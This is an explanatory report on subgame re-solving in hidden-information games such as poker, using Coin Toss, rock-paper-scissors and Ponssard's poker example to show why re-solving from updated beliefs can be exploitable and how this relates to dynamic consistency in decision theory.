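# Safe and unsafe subgame re-solving in games with hidden information

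## Why replan during a game, and what does hidden information change?

Subgame re-solving helps a program play a large game well with limited computation. The program works out a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand, then computes a better one during play for the part of the game it has reached. Programs for chess and checkers have replanned from the current position since the 1950s. Replanning is harder in poker and other games with hidden information, because a program that replans from its updated beliefs alone can produce a strategy that a good opponent exploits. Researchers call re-solving safe if it guarantees that the program is no more exploitable than under its original strategy, and unsafe if it doesn't guarantee this.

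### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

The theory mostly concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In this report, the agent is the player who replans, and the opponent is the other player. A strategy, or policy, gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can be in. In rock-paper-scissors, a strategy consists of three probabilities, one for each move.

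If the agent always plays rock, the opponent's best response (the strategy that earns most against a fixed strategy) is paper, which wins a point every round. If the agent plays each move a third of the time, every response earns zero on average. Two players who both do this are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing strategy alone. Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against a strategy than against an equilibrium strategy. It is 1 for always playing rock and 0 for the even mixture.

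An equilibrium strategy can choose some actions more often than others. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of Matching Pennies in which the agent scores 1 if both players pick Heads, 2 if both pick Tails, and 0 if they differ. The agent should pick Heads two thirds of the time, even though matching on Tails scores double. It then averages 2/3 whatever the opponent does (2/3 × 1 against Heads, 1/3 × 2 against Tails). If it favoured Tails, an opponent could hold its average below 1/2 by always picking Heads.

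In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also has the best possible worst case, which is why poker programs aim for one. Exploitability measures how a strategy does in that worst case, so it is a poor guide to how much a player wins from weak opponents. Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

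A history is the complete record of a game so far, including cards that only one player has seen. An information set contains all the histories that a player cannot tell apart when acting. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a Jack, a Queen and a King, each player gets one card. A player who holds the Queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. Those two histories form one information set, so the player must call with the same probability in both.

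### Why poker programs start from a blueprint

In heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. At every stage the players may fold, match a bet, or raise by almost any amount up to everything they have. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ decision points, or information sets, in the version that the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted in 2010, which has forced opening bets ("blinds") of $50 and $100 and $20,000 per player. Most of these exist because players can bet any whole number of dollars. The 2009 version, with $1 and $2 blinds and $400 per player, had the same amount of money relative to the blinds but only about 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ information sets.

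The standard solution method, counterfactual regret minimisation, is a form of self-play that stores two numbers for every action at every information set. Johanson calculated that it would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes (10¹⁶² bytes) of memory for the larger game.

So programmers shrink the game first. They merge situations that hardly differ, such as bets of $99 and $101, and solve the smaller game, which they call an abstraction. They use its solution as a strategy for the real game. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) call such a strategy, or any other approximate solution of the whole game, a blueprint.

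A blueprint can be very rough. If the abstraction contains bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips and the opponent bets 12,000, the program has to treat the bet as one of those two, so it misjudges how much it must pay to stay in. Schmid reports a test in which Lisy and Bowling ran a simple program that looks only two actions ahead against three strong abstraction-based programs from 2014 and 2016. At its most damaging settings, the simple program won between 3,300 and 4,700 mbb/h (thousandths of a big blind, the larger forced bet, per hand) from them, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750 mbb/h.

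Another program in the same test merged bets but not cards, which helps locate the fault. The attacker lost to it when limited to the bet sizes in the program's abstraction, but won about 2,400 mbb/h when it could choose among 56 sizes. These figures are also lower bounds, because a perfect best response would win at least as much.

Replanning is an obvious remedy. After a particular sequence of bets and shared cards, nearly all of the game tree can no longer be reached, so the program can use all its available computation on the rest, modeling finer bet sizes and the opponent's actual 12,000-chip bet. The blueprint stays unchanged everywhere else. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, credit this technique with making the central difference in reaching superhuman play at no-limit hold'em. Libratus and DeepStack,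 the first programs to beat professionals at the game, both relied on it.

### Why chess and checkers come apart into positions

In a game of perfect information, both players can see the full position. Its value under best play depends only on the moves still available from it, not on how the players got there or what would have happened in positions they avoided.

The minimax algorithm uses this. It starts from the final positions, whose results are known, and works backwards. At each earlier position, the player to move takes the option with the best value for them, and that becomes the value of the position. Every position ends up with a single value, and a program can find the best move in any position by searching from there onwards, ignoring the rest of the game. When the end is too far away to search, as it usually is in chess, the program looks some moves ahead and estimates the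 value of each position it reaches. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked like this.

Schmid shows that even without hidden information, a player who makes an equilibrium move in every position can be highly exploitable if the moves come from different, incompatible equilibria. Minimax avoids this problem by ensuring that play is optimal in each position treated as a game of its own. Schmid adds that the corresponding condition is not enough in games with hidden information.

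Decomposition saves a lot of memory. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, note that cutting a game of *S* states halfway to the end leaves pieces of roughly √*S* states, and a computer needs to hold only one piece at a time. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ states, and Schaeffer and colleagues solved it in 2007. Limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes, has over a thousand times fewer states, but Bowling's team essentially solved it only in 2015, without dividing it into pieces.

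### Why a hidden-information subgame starts from many histories

A poker player cannot replan from the current position, because the player does not know which of more than a thousand possible hands the opponent holds. Replanning must also account for what the opponent thinks the player might hold, since the opponent's play depends on it.

Schmid gives an example with only four possible deals: Ace–Ace, King–Ace, King–King and Queen–Queen, with the agent's card listed first. Suppose the agent holds an Ace. It then knows that the opponent also holds an Ace, but the opponent cannot rule out that the agent has a King. To predict how the opponent will play, the agent has to work out what it would do itself with a King, and with a King it would have to allow for an opponent who also has one. The analysis therefore has to include King–King, even though the agent knows that deal did not happen, and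 can leave out only Queen–Queen.

Burch and colleagues build this regress into their definition of a subgame. If a subgame contains a history, it also contains every history that can follow from it and every history that either player could confuse with it. A poker subgame is therefore a forest of many trees, rather than the single tree that grows from a chess position.

The usual shortcut is to start from a public state, which is the set of all histories consistent with what every player has observed, such as the bets and the shared cards. In the four-deal game, this would add Queen–Queen back, which does no harm. In hold'em, a public state before any shared cards appear contains 1,326 × 1,225 = 1,624,350 possible deals.

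To solve a game from a list of starting histories, the agent also needs the probability of each history, which depends on how the players acted earlier. An opponent who raises only with strong hands and one who raises with every hand can produce the same public state, but the hands they are likely to hold are very different. The probability of a history is the probability of the deal multiplied by the probabilities of the agent's and the opponent's earlier actions. Schmid uses this to describe the situation with one range per player (a probability distribution over the private cards that player may hold) instead of a probability for every deal. The agent knows the odds of the deal and its own strategy, but it can only assume the opponent's.

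Values change as well. A chess position has one value, but a poker subgame has a value for each information set at its start, because a pair of aces and a pair of twos are not worth the same. The useful quantity here is the counterfactual value. In plain words, it is what the opponent would get at an information set *I* if it had played to reach it:

*v*(*I*) = Σ *w*(*h*)·*u*(*h*) / Σ *w*(*h*), summed over the histories *h* in *I*.

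Here *u*(*h*) is the opponent's expected payoff from history *h* onwards, and *w*(*h*) is the contribution of chance and the agent to the probability of reaching *h*. The formula leaves out the opponent's own earlier probabilities, so a hand that the opponent would rarely bring into the subgame still has a definite value there. If the opponent plays optimally from *I* onwards against the agent's strategy, the result is the counterfactual best-response value.

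For example, consider rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent moves first, in secret. If the agent always plays rock, the opponent's counterfactual values are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. If the agent plays each move with equal probability, all three values are 0.

### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm devised a small game to show what goes wrong if a player looks only at the subgame. A fair coin lands Heads or Tails, and only the opponent sees it. The opponent either sells the coin, which ends the game for present purposes, or plays, in which case the agent guesses how the coin landed. Heads is lucky and sells at a profit. Tails is unlucky, and the opponent has to pay to get rid of it. The payoffs to the opponent, in dollars, are these:

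| Coin | Opponent sells | Opponent plays, agent guesses Heads | Opponent plays, agent guesses Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.50 | −1 | +1 |
| Tails | −0.50 | +1 | −1 |

The agent can also forfeit, which gives the opponent $1 and is never worth doing. The subgame after "play" starts from two histories, one for each side of the coin, and the agent cannot tell them apart.

Suppose the agent guesses Heads with probability *q*. Playing a Heads coin then earns the opponent (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*, and playing a Tails coin earns 2*q* − 1. These are the opponent's two counterfactual values in the subgame. The agent wants neither value to exceed what the opponent would earn by selling that coin. For Heads that requires 1 − 2*q* ≤ 0.50, so *q* must be at least 1/4. For Tails it requires 2*q* − 1 ≤ −0.50, so *q* can be at most 1/4. Only *q* = 1/4 satisfies both conditions, so the agent guesses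 Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%. The opponent then averages zero, and the agent cannot reduce that further because the opponent can always average zero by selling every coin.

If the agent guesses Heads with any probability *q* other than 1/4, an opponent who responds optimally wins an average of |*q* − 1/4| dollars per game. An agent who always guesses Heads loses $0.75, since the opponent sells every Heads coin and plays every Tails coin. Always guessing Tails loses $0.25, and so does guessing each side half the time, which may seem natural with a fair coin.

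If the selling prices are swapped, so that Heads sells for −$0.50 and Tails for +$0.50, the same calculation gives |*q* − 3/4|, and the agent should guess Heads 75% of the time. An agent who stuck to the old 25% would lose $0.50 a game. Yet the subgame has the same two starting histories, the same guesses and the same payoffs as before. The only difference is in a branch that the players did not take, so computation inside the subgame cannot reveal it.

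Decision theorists call an agent updateful if it picks the best action given what it has observed. When the opponent plays in Coin Toss, such an agent estimates how likely the coin is to be Heads and guesses the likelier side. An updateless agent follows the policy with the best ex ante value, which is the value of a whole strategy judged before the agent has observed anything. In Coin Toss, that policy is to guess Heads a quarter of the time.

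## How does re-solving from updated beliefs become exploitable?

The obvious way to replan in a game with hidden information is to treat the opponent's earlier moves as evidence. A blueprint normally includes a strategy for each player, so the agent can use it to work out how likely each hand is after a given sequence of bets, and then solve the rest of the game from there. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving. It has four steps:

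1. Assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far.
2. For each history *h* at the start of the subgame, compute *π*(*h*), the probability of reaching *h* under that assumption.
3. Divide by the total over all the starting histories. The agent's belief in *h* is then *π*(*h*) / Σ *π*(*h′*).
4. Build a new game that opens with a chance move, which picks a starting history with these probabilities, and continues with the subgame. Solve it, and play the agent's half of the solution in place of the blueprint.

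Steps 2 and 3 apply Bayes' rule. The weights differ from the weights *w*(*h*) in a counterfactual value only because *π*(*h*) includes the opponent's own earlier probabilities. In the real game, the opponent can change those probabilities at will. The new game replaces them with a chance move with fixed odds, so the solution only has to hold up against changes the opponent makes after the subgame begins.

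### A wrong belief in Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm try the procedure on Coin Toss with a deliberately poor blueprint. The opponent plays with probability 3/4 when the coin is Heads and 1/2 when it is Tails, and otherwise sells the coin. When the opponent plays, the agent guesses Heads with probability 1/2, guesses Tails with probability 1/4, and forfeits with probability 1/4.

The coin is fair, so under the blueprint the opponent plays a Heads coin in 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of all games and a Tails coin in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The agent's belief in Heads is therefore (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/4) = 0.6. With that belief, guessing Heads wins an average of $0.20, guessing Tails loses an average of $0.20, and forfeiting loses $1, so the solution is to guess Heads every time.

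That strategy loses $0.75 a game to an opponent who sells every Heads coin and plays every Tails coin. Against the original blueprint, the opponent could win at most $0.50 a game, by selling Heads for $0.50 and playing Tails for an expected $0.50. Replanning has made the agent 50% more exploitable, when the right strategy would have reduced its loss to zero.

| Agent's strategy after "play" | Opponent's value for playing Heads | Opponent's value for playing Tails | Opponent's average if it follows the blueprint | Opponent's average if it responds optimally |
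|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | +0.50 | +0.0625 | +0.50 |
| Unsafe re-solving (always Heads) | −1 | +1 | −0.1875 | +0.75 |
| Optimum (Heads 1/4, Tails 3/4) | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

As the fourth column shows, if the opponent follows the blueprint, re-solving improves the agent's result by 25 cents a game, and no other strategy in the subgame would do better. The computation is correct for an opponent whose earlier play is fixed, but the actual opponent can change how they play before the subgame.

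It might seem that a better blueprint would make the problem fade away, since the beliefs would be closer to the truth. In Coin Toss it doesn't. Suppose the opponent plays a fraction *a* of its Heads coins and a fraction *b* of its Tails coins, while the agent guesses Heads with probability *q* and never forfeits. Selling everything averages zero. Playing a Heads coin instead of selling it changes the opponent's payoff by 0.5 − 2*q*, and playing a Tails coin changes it by 2*q* − 0.5. Each side comes up half the time, so the opponent's average per game is

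(*b* − *a*)(*q* − 1/4).

Unsafe re-solving holds *a* and *b* at their blueprint values and picks the *q* that minimizes this. The solution is *q* = 1 if *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, and *q* = 0 if *b* is larger. The safe value of 1/4 is never the unique solution.

Suppose that in an almost perfect blueprint, the opponent plays 51% of its Heads coins and 50% of its Tails coins, and the agent guesses Heads exactly a quarter of the time, which makes the agent's strategy unexploitable. Re-solving replaces that strategy with "always Heads", which gains 0.75 cents per game against the blueprint opponent but loses 75 cents per game against a best response. Revising the belief after a run of losses does not help much, because an agent that switches to guessing Tails gives the opponent a reason to start playing its Heads coins again.

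### Ties that correct beliefs leave open

Re-solving can still produce a bad strategy when the beliefs are exactly right, that is, when the blueprint is an equilibrium and the opponent has been following it.

Burch and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent moves first, in secret, and the subgame is the agent's reply. In equilibrium the agent correctly believes that it faces rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, so every reply has an expected payoff of zero. "Always rock" is therefore as good a solution to the subgame as any other, and a solver may return it even though an opponent who switches to paper would then win every round.

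Many strategies for a subgame can have the same value when the opponent can change its play only inside that subgame, but only some of them keep that value when the opponent can also change its earlier moves. Solving the subgame alone gives no reason to choose those strategies over the others.

*Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses the same example to rule out a simpler explanation, that the failure comes from combining parts of different equilibria. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, and in this form it has only one subgame. Even if the agent combines an exact equilibrium strategy for the opening with an exact solution to the subgame, the resulting strategy can still be exploitable.

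Coin Toss has the same weakness. An equilibrium strategy for the opponent must guarantee it an average payoff of at least zero whatever *q* is, which requires *a* = *b* by the formula above. So whenever an equilibrium opponent plays at all, it plays Heads and Tails coins equally often. The agent's correct belief is then 50% for each side, both guesses have an average payoff of zero, and every *q* from 0 to 1 solves the subgame, even though only *q* = 1/4 is safe.

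Ties like these occur wherever an equilibrium strategy randomises. A player mixes two actions in equilibrium only if both have the same expected value given its beliefs, because otherwise it would drop the worse one. The agent can therefore use its beliefs to work out which actions belong in the mixture, but not how often to play each. In Coin Toss, those proportions depend on the selling prices, which are outside the subgame.

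Choosing evenly among tied actions doesn't always prevent exploitation. It happens to give the right answer in rock-paper-scissors, but in Coin Toss an agent who guesses each side half the time can lose $0.25 a game. Ruling out dominated strategies (those for which another strategy always does at least as well and sometimes better) doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors, because it doesn't eliminate rock, which is the best reply to scissors.

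The two faults need different repairs. In the first Coin Toss example, the agent strictly preferred the wrong action because its belief was false, and an accurate belief would have removed that preference. With an equilibrium blueprint, the agent is indifferent between the actions, and a more accurate belief about the opponent's past play will not break the tie correctly.

The damage a tie can do depends on what the opponent can still do once the subgame has begun. Ganzfried and Sandholm prove a guarantee for the case where the opening strategies are fixed and every subgame strategy with exploitability above *ε* in the whole game also has exploitability above *δ* within the subgame. In that case, solving the subgame to within *δ* gives a strategy within *ε* of equilibrium in the whole game.

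If the opponent first openly picks which of several card games to play, and all the hidden information comes afterwards, *ε* equals *δ* and re-solving is harmless. In rock-paper-scissors, at the other extreme, the opponent has no move left in the subgame, so *ε* is 1 even when *δ* is 0. Ganzfried and Sandholm admit that the result is "somewhat trivial", and it is hard to apply because its premise is close to what one would want to find out. It does explain why these toy games are such severe cases. A poker opponent who can still bet and fold can punish some bad strategies inside the subgame, so a solver will avoid those strategies.

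### From bridge to no-limit poker

Bridge programmers ran into part of this problem before poker programmers did. Their standard method was to deal the unseen cards at random many times, solve each deal as if all the cards were face up, and choose the play that did best on average. Frank and Basin (1998), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, identified two faults in this method. The first, strategy fusion, is that a player in the simulated deals can act differently depending on cards it couldn't actually see. The second, non-locality, is that the value of a position depends on parts of the game outside the tree below it.

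The faults mattered in practice. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (1998) reports that random dealing solved 66% of a large set of bridge problems, while the paper's new algorithm solved over 95%. Re-solving a poker subgame avoids strategy fusion, because the solver keeps information sets intact and must choose one strategy for all the histories that a player can't tell apart. But it doesn't address non-local influences, such as the selling price of a Heads coin.

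In poker, the idea of solving later rounds separately goes back at least to Billings, Burch and colleagues (2003), in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*. They reduced two-player limit hold'em, with about 10¹⁸ states, to a set of models with about 10⁷ states each. Some models covered the betting before any shared cards appear, and others covered the three rounds after that. The later models needed the probability of each hand as an input. Billings and colleagues recognized that working out the correct probabilities would normally require solving the whole game, which would make splitting it pointless.

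Billings and colleagues tried two ways round this. Their program PsOpti1 ignored the early betting and treated every hand as equally likely. PsOpti2 solved a simplified version of the first three rounds, used the result to estimate each player's hands, and passed the estimates to seven later models, one for each opening sequence of bets that leads to more cards. They expected this to be equivalent, in theory, to solving the much larger tree, limited by the accuracy of the early model. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample, because the ties would remain even with perfect estimates. They had recognised the danger of wrong beliefs but not the danger of ties.

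PsOpti1 nonetheless beat PsOpti2 by 0.09 small bets per hand (a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds). Billings and colleagues found this suspicious and discovered programming errors in PsOpti2. They also thought that a poor grouping of hands in the early model might have skewed its estimates. Because the losing program had bugs, the match is weak evidence about whether rough beliefs are worse than none.

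A third program, PsOpti0, also assumed that all hands were equally likely. When both players could only call before the shared cards were dealt, this assumption was correct, and PsOpti0 beat an older program, Poki, by 0.144 small bets per hand. In the full game, its lead shrank to 0.001. PsOpti0 called with every hand early on, so some of that drop must come from this crude play rather than from its beliefs about Poki's cards.

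These programs used solutions prepared in advance, whereas Gilpin and Sandholm's programs computed part of their strategy during play. The first, GS1 (2006), had precomputed strategies for the first two betting rounds, calculated as if nobody would bet afterwards, and solved the last two rounds during play. *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007) describes its successor, later known as GS2. Gilpin and Sandholm used six days and 70 gigabytes of memory on a model of the first three rounds, then discarded the third-round strategy because it relied on a rough estimate of the fourth.

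When the fourth shared card appeared, GS2 updated its beliefs about the players' hands by applying Bayes' rule to the precomputed strategies and the betting so far. It then built and solved a small model of the rest of the hand, with 10 classes of hand in the third round and 100 in the fourth, usually in under a minute. These steps make up the whole unsafe procedure. According to Gilpin and Sandholm, its appeal was that the program could base its strategy on the actual cards on the table and bets, which have too many possible combinations to prepare for each one in advance.

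Ganzfried and Sandholm brought the method to no-limit hold'em, re-solving the final betting round. They also corrected how GS1 and GS2 computed beliefs, which had treated the two players' hands as independent even though a card in one hand can't be in the other. Checking all pairs of the 1,081 possible hands against the blueprint would have been too slow during play. Their program instead looked up each hand once per player, multiplied the results, and set the probability of any pair that shared a card to zero.

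A hand they describe shows how extreme such beliefs can be. The program held a ten and an eight, with king, queen, jack, six and two on the table. This was the 296th weakest of 1,081 possible hands, so many hands were weaker. But the program put its chance of having the better hand at zero, because under the blueprint the opponent would never have played that way with anything worse. A real opponent could have reached the final round with a weaker hand, and the solver would have given that possibility no weight.

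Ganzfried and Sandholm warn in their abstract that the method "can produce highly exploitable strategies in some games", and they repeat in their conclusion that the result need not be an equilibrium of the full game. They used it anyway because it let their program solve its model of the final round exactly, with finer distinctions between hands, and correct the pot size when an opponent had made a bet that the blueprint didn't contain. With re-solving, the program also did better than the blueprint alone against the two strongest programs from the 2013 poker competition.

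Methods with guarantees had begun to appear by then, but Ganzfried and Sandholm judged them impractical for this purpose. Researchers had tested the method of Burch and colleagues only on Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with 936 information sets. Ganzfried and Sandholm thought some variants of poker might belong to the class of games in which the simple method is guaranteed to work well, but they left the question open.

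## Why does updating fail here when it is harmless for a lone decision maker?

Someone deciding alone can safely wait for the evidence, update on it and then pick the best action. A doctor who expects a test result can write down a treatment for each possible result in advance, or wait and choose when the result arrives. If she applies Bayes' rule correctly, she does equally well either way. The short proof of this fails in Coin Toss because the opponent influences what the agent observes.

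### Why a lone decision maker can wait

Suppose the doctor makes observation *o* with probability P(*o*), and her policy π prescribes the action π(*o*) in response. The ex ante value of the policy is

*V*(π) = Σ P(*o*) · E[*u* | *o*, π(*o*)], summed over the possible observations,

where E[*u* | *o*, π(*o*)] is her expected payoff given the observation and the action. Her response to each observation appears in only one term, and the policy has no effect on P(*o*). If she improves her response to one result, that term goes up and the others stay the same. The best policy therefore consists of the best response to each result, and she can find each response without thinking about results she didn't get.

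Economists call a decision maker dynamically consistent if her later preferences agree with her earlier ones in this way. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) also gives the converse, that an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent only if she updates by Bayes' rule.

The argument assumes that she remembers what she has seen and done. If she makes several decisions in a row, the later terms also contain the probabilities of her own earlier actions, but these only scale the terms and don't change which later action is best. The argument also assumes that what she plans to do after a result cannot affect how likely that result is.

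Coin Toss satisfies these conditions if a machine takes the opponent's place. Suppose the machine plays 3/4 of its Heads coins and 1/2 of its Tails coins whatever the agent does, as in Brown and Sandholm's blueprint. The agent then sees "play" in 5/8 of games and "sell" in 3/8. If it guesses Heads with probability *q* and never forfeits, its average winnings are

5/8 × (0.4*q* − 0.2) + 3/8 × 1/6.

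The bracket is the agent's average winnings after "play", when its belief in Heads is 0.6. The 1/6 is its average winnings after "sell", which is positive because the machine sells more Tails coins than Heads coins. The selling prices affect the agent's winnings but not its decision, because only the first term contains *q*. The best choice is therefore *q* = 1 both before and after the agent sees the machine's move.

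### Why the sum no longer splits against an opponent

A real opponent looks at the coin before deciding whether to sell it, and in the worst case also knows *q*. For each side of the coin, the opponent picks the better of selling and playing, so their best average per game is

*W*(*q*) = ½ · max(0.5, 1 − 2*q*) + ½ · max(−0.5, 2*q* − 1).

This simplifies to the |*q* − 1/4| found earlier, but the longer form makes it easier to see what has changed. The sum is now over what the opponent sees, the side of the coin, whereas the lone decision maker's sum was over what she herself sees. Each maximum compares a payoff from the agent's "sell" branch with a payoff from its "play" branch. The terms can't be regrouped into one part for each branch with fixed weights, because *q* affects which branch the opponent chooses.

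| Agent's chance of guessing Heads | Opponent's best reply | Chance of Heads after "play" | Agent's best guess given that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Play Heads, sell Tails | 100% | Heads |
| Exactly 1/4 | All replies are equally good | Depends on the reply | Depends on the reply |
| Above 1/4 | Sell Heads, play Tails | 0% | Tails |

Each time the agent follows the last column, it crosses 1/4 and the opponent's best reply changes.

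In Brown and Sandholm's full version of the game, selling leads to another subgame, so the selling prices depend on how the agent plays there. If the agent changes its strategy after "sell", the right value of *q* after "play" may change too.

### Doesn't an equilibrium strategy already agree with updating?

A serious objection to this account is that updating from the right beliefs never contradicts the plan, and the failures come from bad beliefs. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. If we hold the opponent's equilibrium strategy fixed, the opponent is no different from the machine, and the lone decision maker's argument applies. The agent's equilibrium strategy must then be optimal after every observation that has positive probability, since otherwise the agent could improve one term of the sum and so the total. Ponssard (1974), in *E-Bayesian Solutions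 of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, calls optimal strategies "Bayesian" for this reason.

The premise is correct, but it only shows that the plan is one of the best replies. The agent still has to find the plan among the other replies that tie with it, as in rock-paper-scissors and Coin Toss.

A graph of the opponent's average winnings against *q* shows why beliefs alone can't do this in Coin Toss. The opponent has four ways to act before the subgame, and each gives a straight line:

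- selling both kinds of coin gives 0;
- playing both kinds gives 0;
- playing only Heads coins gives 1/4 − *q*;
- playing only Tails coins gives *q* − 1/4.

A belief about how the opponent has acted corresponds to one of these lines or a weighted average of them, which is also a straight line. The agent wants the lowest point on that line, but 1/4 is never the only lowest point on a straight line. The worst case at each *q* is the highest of the lines, and together these worst cases form a V with its lowest point at 1/4. To find that point, the agent needs to know where the two sloping lines cross, which depends on the selling prices.

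The objection also covers only the moves that an equilibrium opponent would make. A small poker game in Ponssard's *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1974) shows what can happen after other moves. The opponent gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may drop out, make a small raise or make a big raise. The agent, who can't see the card, may answer a raise by dropping or calling. Dropping out gives the opponent 0, and the other payoffs to the opponent are these:

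| Opponent's card | Small raise, agent drops | Small raise, agent calls | Big raise, agent drops | Big raise, agent calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Low | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

In equilibrium, the opponent makes a big raise with every high card and two thirds of low cards, and drops out with the rest. The agent calls a big raise a third of the time. The opponent then averages 5/3 with a high card and 0 with a low one, or 5/6 overall.

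The opponent never makes a small raise in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule gives no belief after one, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. The agent still needs a reply, and in equilibrium it calls between 1/2 and 2/3 of the time, which stops a small raise from earning more than 5/3 with a high card or 0 with a low one. If the agent tried to maximise its expected payoff, it would mix only if it put the chance of a high card at exactly 2/3. If it thought a high card was likelier than that, it would always drop, and the opponent could then make a small raise with every low card and average 4/3.

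Ponssard did not think this clearly favored the plan. He described the agent's reply to the small raise as a threat, and argued that in a game played only once there is no theoretical reason to carry out the threat after the opponent has made the mistake. The agent could instead guess how the mistake came about and exploit it, but Ponssard accepted that the guess might stop making sense if the opponent knew the agent's strategy. That is a serious drawback for a poker program, because an opponent can study its play over thousands of hands.

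### Why being cautious after updating doesn't help

An agent that distrusts its beliefs might ignore them and choose the action with the best worst-case outcome given what it has seen. This rule might seem suitable during the game because equilibrium strategies have the best worst-case outcome before the game starts.

The strategy with the best worst case before play begins may not have the best worst case partway through. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Aumann and Maschler (1972) gave examples that they believed cast doubt on the usual advice to play minimax strategies (those with the best worst case) in games that unfold move by move. Ponssard restates their argument using the big raise in his poker game. If the opponent raises only with high cards, the agent's equilibrium reply loses 5/3 on average after a raise. Dropping never loses more than 1, so it has the better guarantee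 once the opponent has raised.

But an agent that always drops does worse over the whole game. The opponent can make a big raise with every card and win 1 each time, compared with 5/6 against the equilibrium strategy.

The same happens in Coin Toss. After "play", guessing each side half the time guarantees the agent an average of zero whichever side is up, and no other strategy guarantees more within that branch. Over the whole game, though, this strategy can lose an average of $0.25. The best plan, with *q* = 1/4, loses an average of $0.50 whenever the opponent plays a Heads coin, so it looks riskier once the opponent has played. But an opponent who plays only Heads coins has to sell the Tails coins at a loss of $0.50, which offsets the agent's losses on Heads. An agent that considers only the "play" branch leaves out that offset.

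This kind of inconsistency doesn't require an actual opponent. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example in which a forecaster predicts whether a quantity *Y* is 0 or 1 and loses 1 point if she is wrong. She knows that *Y* is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, she sees a signal *X*, which is also 0 or 1, but she knows nothing about how *X* is related to *Y*. She wants to minimize her worst-case expected loss.

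If she chooses a policy in advance, she should ignore the signal and always predict 1. Her expected loss is then 1/3, no matter how the signal relates to *Y*. No policy can guarantee a lower loss, because the signal might carry no information about *Y*.

Now suppose she waits and sees *X* = 0. The probability that *Y* is 1 given this signal could be anything from 0 to 1, so either prediction could be certain to fail. Her best guarantee is an expected loss of 1/2, which she gets by predicting 0 or 1 with equal probability. The same is true if she sees *X* = 1, so her expected loss rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever signal she sees, and she can work this out in advance.

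If she updates first, then whichever value of *X* she sees, she protects herself against the possibility that *Y* is never 1 when *X* has that value. This can't be true for both values of *X*, because *Y* is 1 two thirds of the time. The separate worst cases she assumes can therefore be worse together than anything possible. Planning ahead avoids this because she looks for the one relationship between *X* and *Y* that makes her total loss largest. If she knew the joint distribution of *X* and *Y*, there would be no worst case to choose, and updating first would do no harm.

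Grünwald and Halpern explain the difference by imagining two games against a bookie who chooses the distribution. If the bookie must choose before the signal appears, the forecaster should follow the policy she chose in advance, even after seeing the signal. If the bookie can choose afterwards, she should update and then choose the action with the best worst case. They conclude there is no real inconsistency as long as she knows which game she is playing. Coin Toss resembles the first game because once the agent sees "play", the opponent can no longer change what they would have done with the other side of the coin.

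### What it takes to make the plan and the update agree

Planning ahead and updating agree for a worst-case chooser if her set of possible distributions is what Epstein and Schneider call rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution that combines the signal probabilities of one member with probabilities of *Y* after each signal taken from any members, which can differ from signal to signal. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, a policy with the best worst case after updating also has the best worst case beforehand. Epstein and Schneider show that a worst-case chooser is dynamically consistent only if her set is rectangular and she updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

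The forecaster's set isn't rectangular. She could make it rectangular, and so become consistent, by adding the missing combinations. But the enlarged set would contain every possible distribution, including one in which *Y* is never 1, so she would lose the one fact she knew.

Coin Toss has the same difficulty. The opponent can play every coin, or can play only coins that land Heads. A rectangular set would have to include a case that combines the two, where every coin lands Heads and the opponent plays it, which is impossible with a fair coin. An agent that prepared for this case anyway would consider it optimal to guess each side half the time, both before and after "play", and would still lose up to $0.25 a game to a real opponent.

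*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) keeps the original set of priors and changes the updating rule instead. In its numerical example, an urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow. A gambler who judges bets by their worst case considers anything from 30 to 50 red balls possible. Someone draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If it is, she receives a fixed payment, 0 in one version and 1 in the other. If it isn't, she bets on black or red and wins 1 if she is right.

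| Payoff for yellow | Fewest winning balls if she plans to bet on black | Fewest winning balls if she plans to bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 80 |

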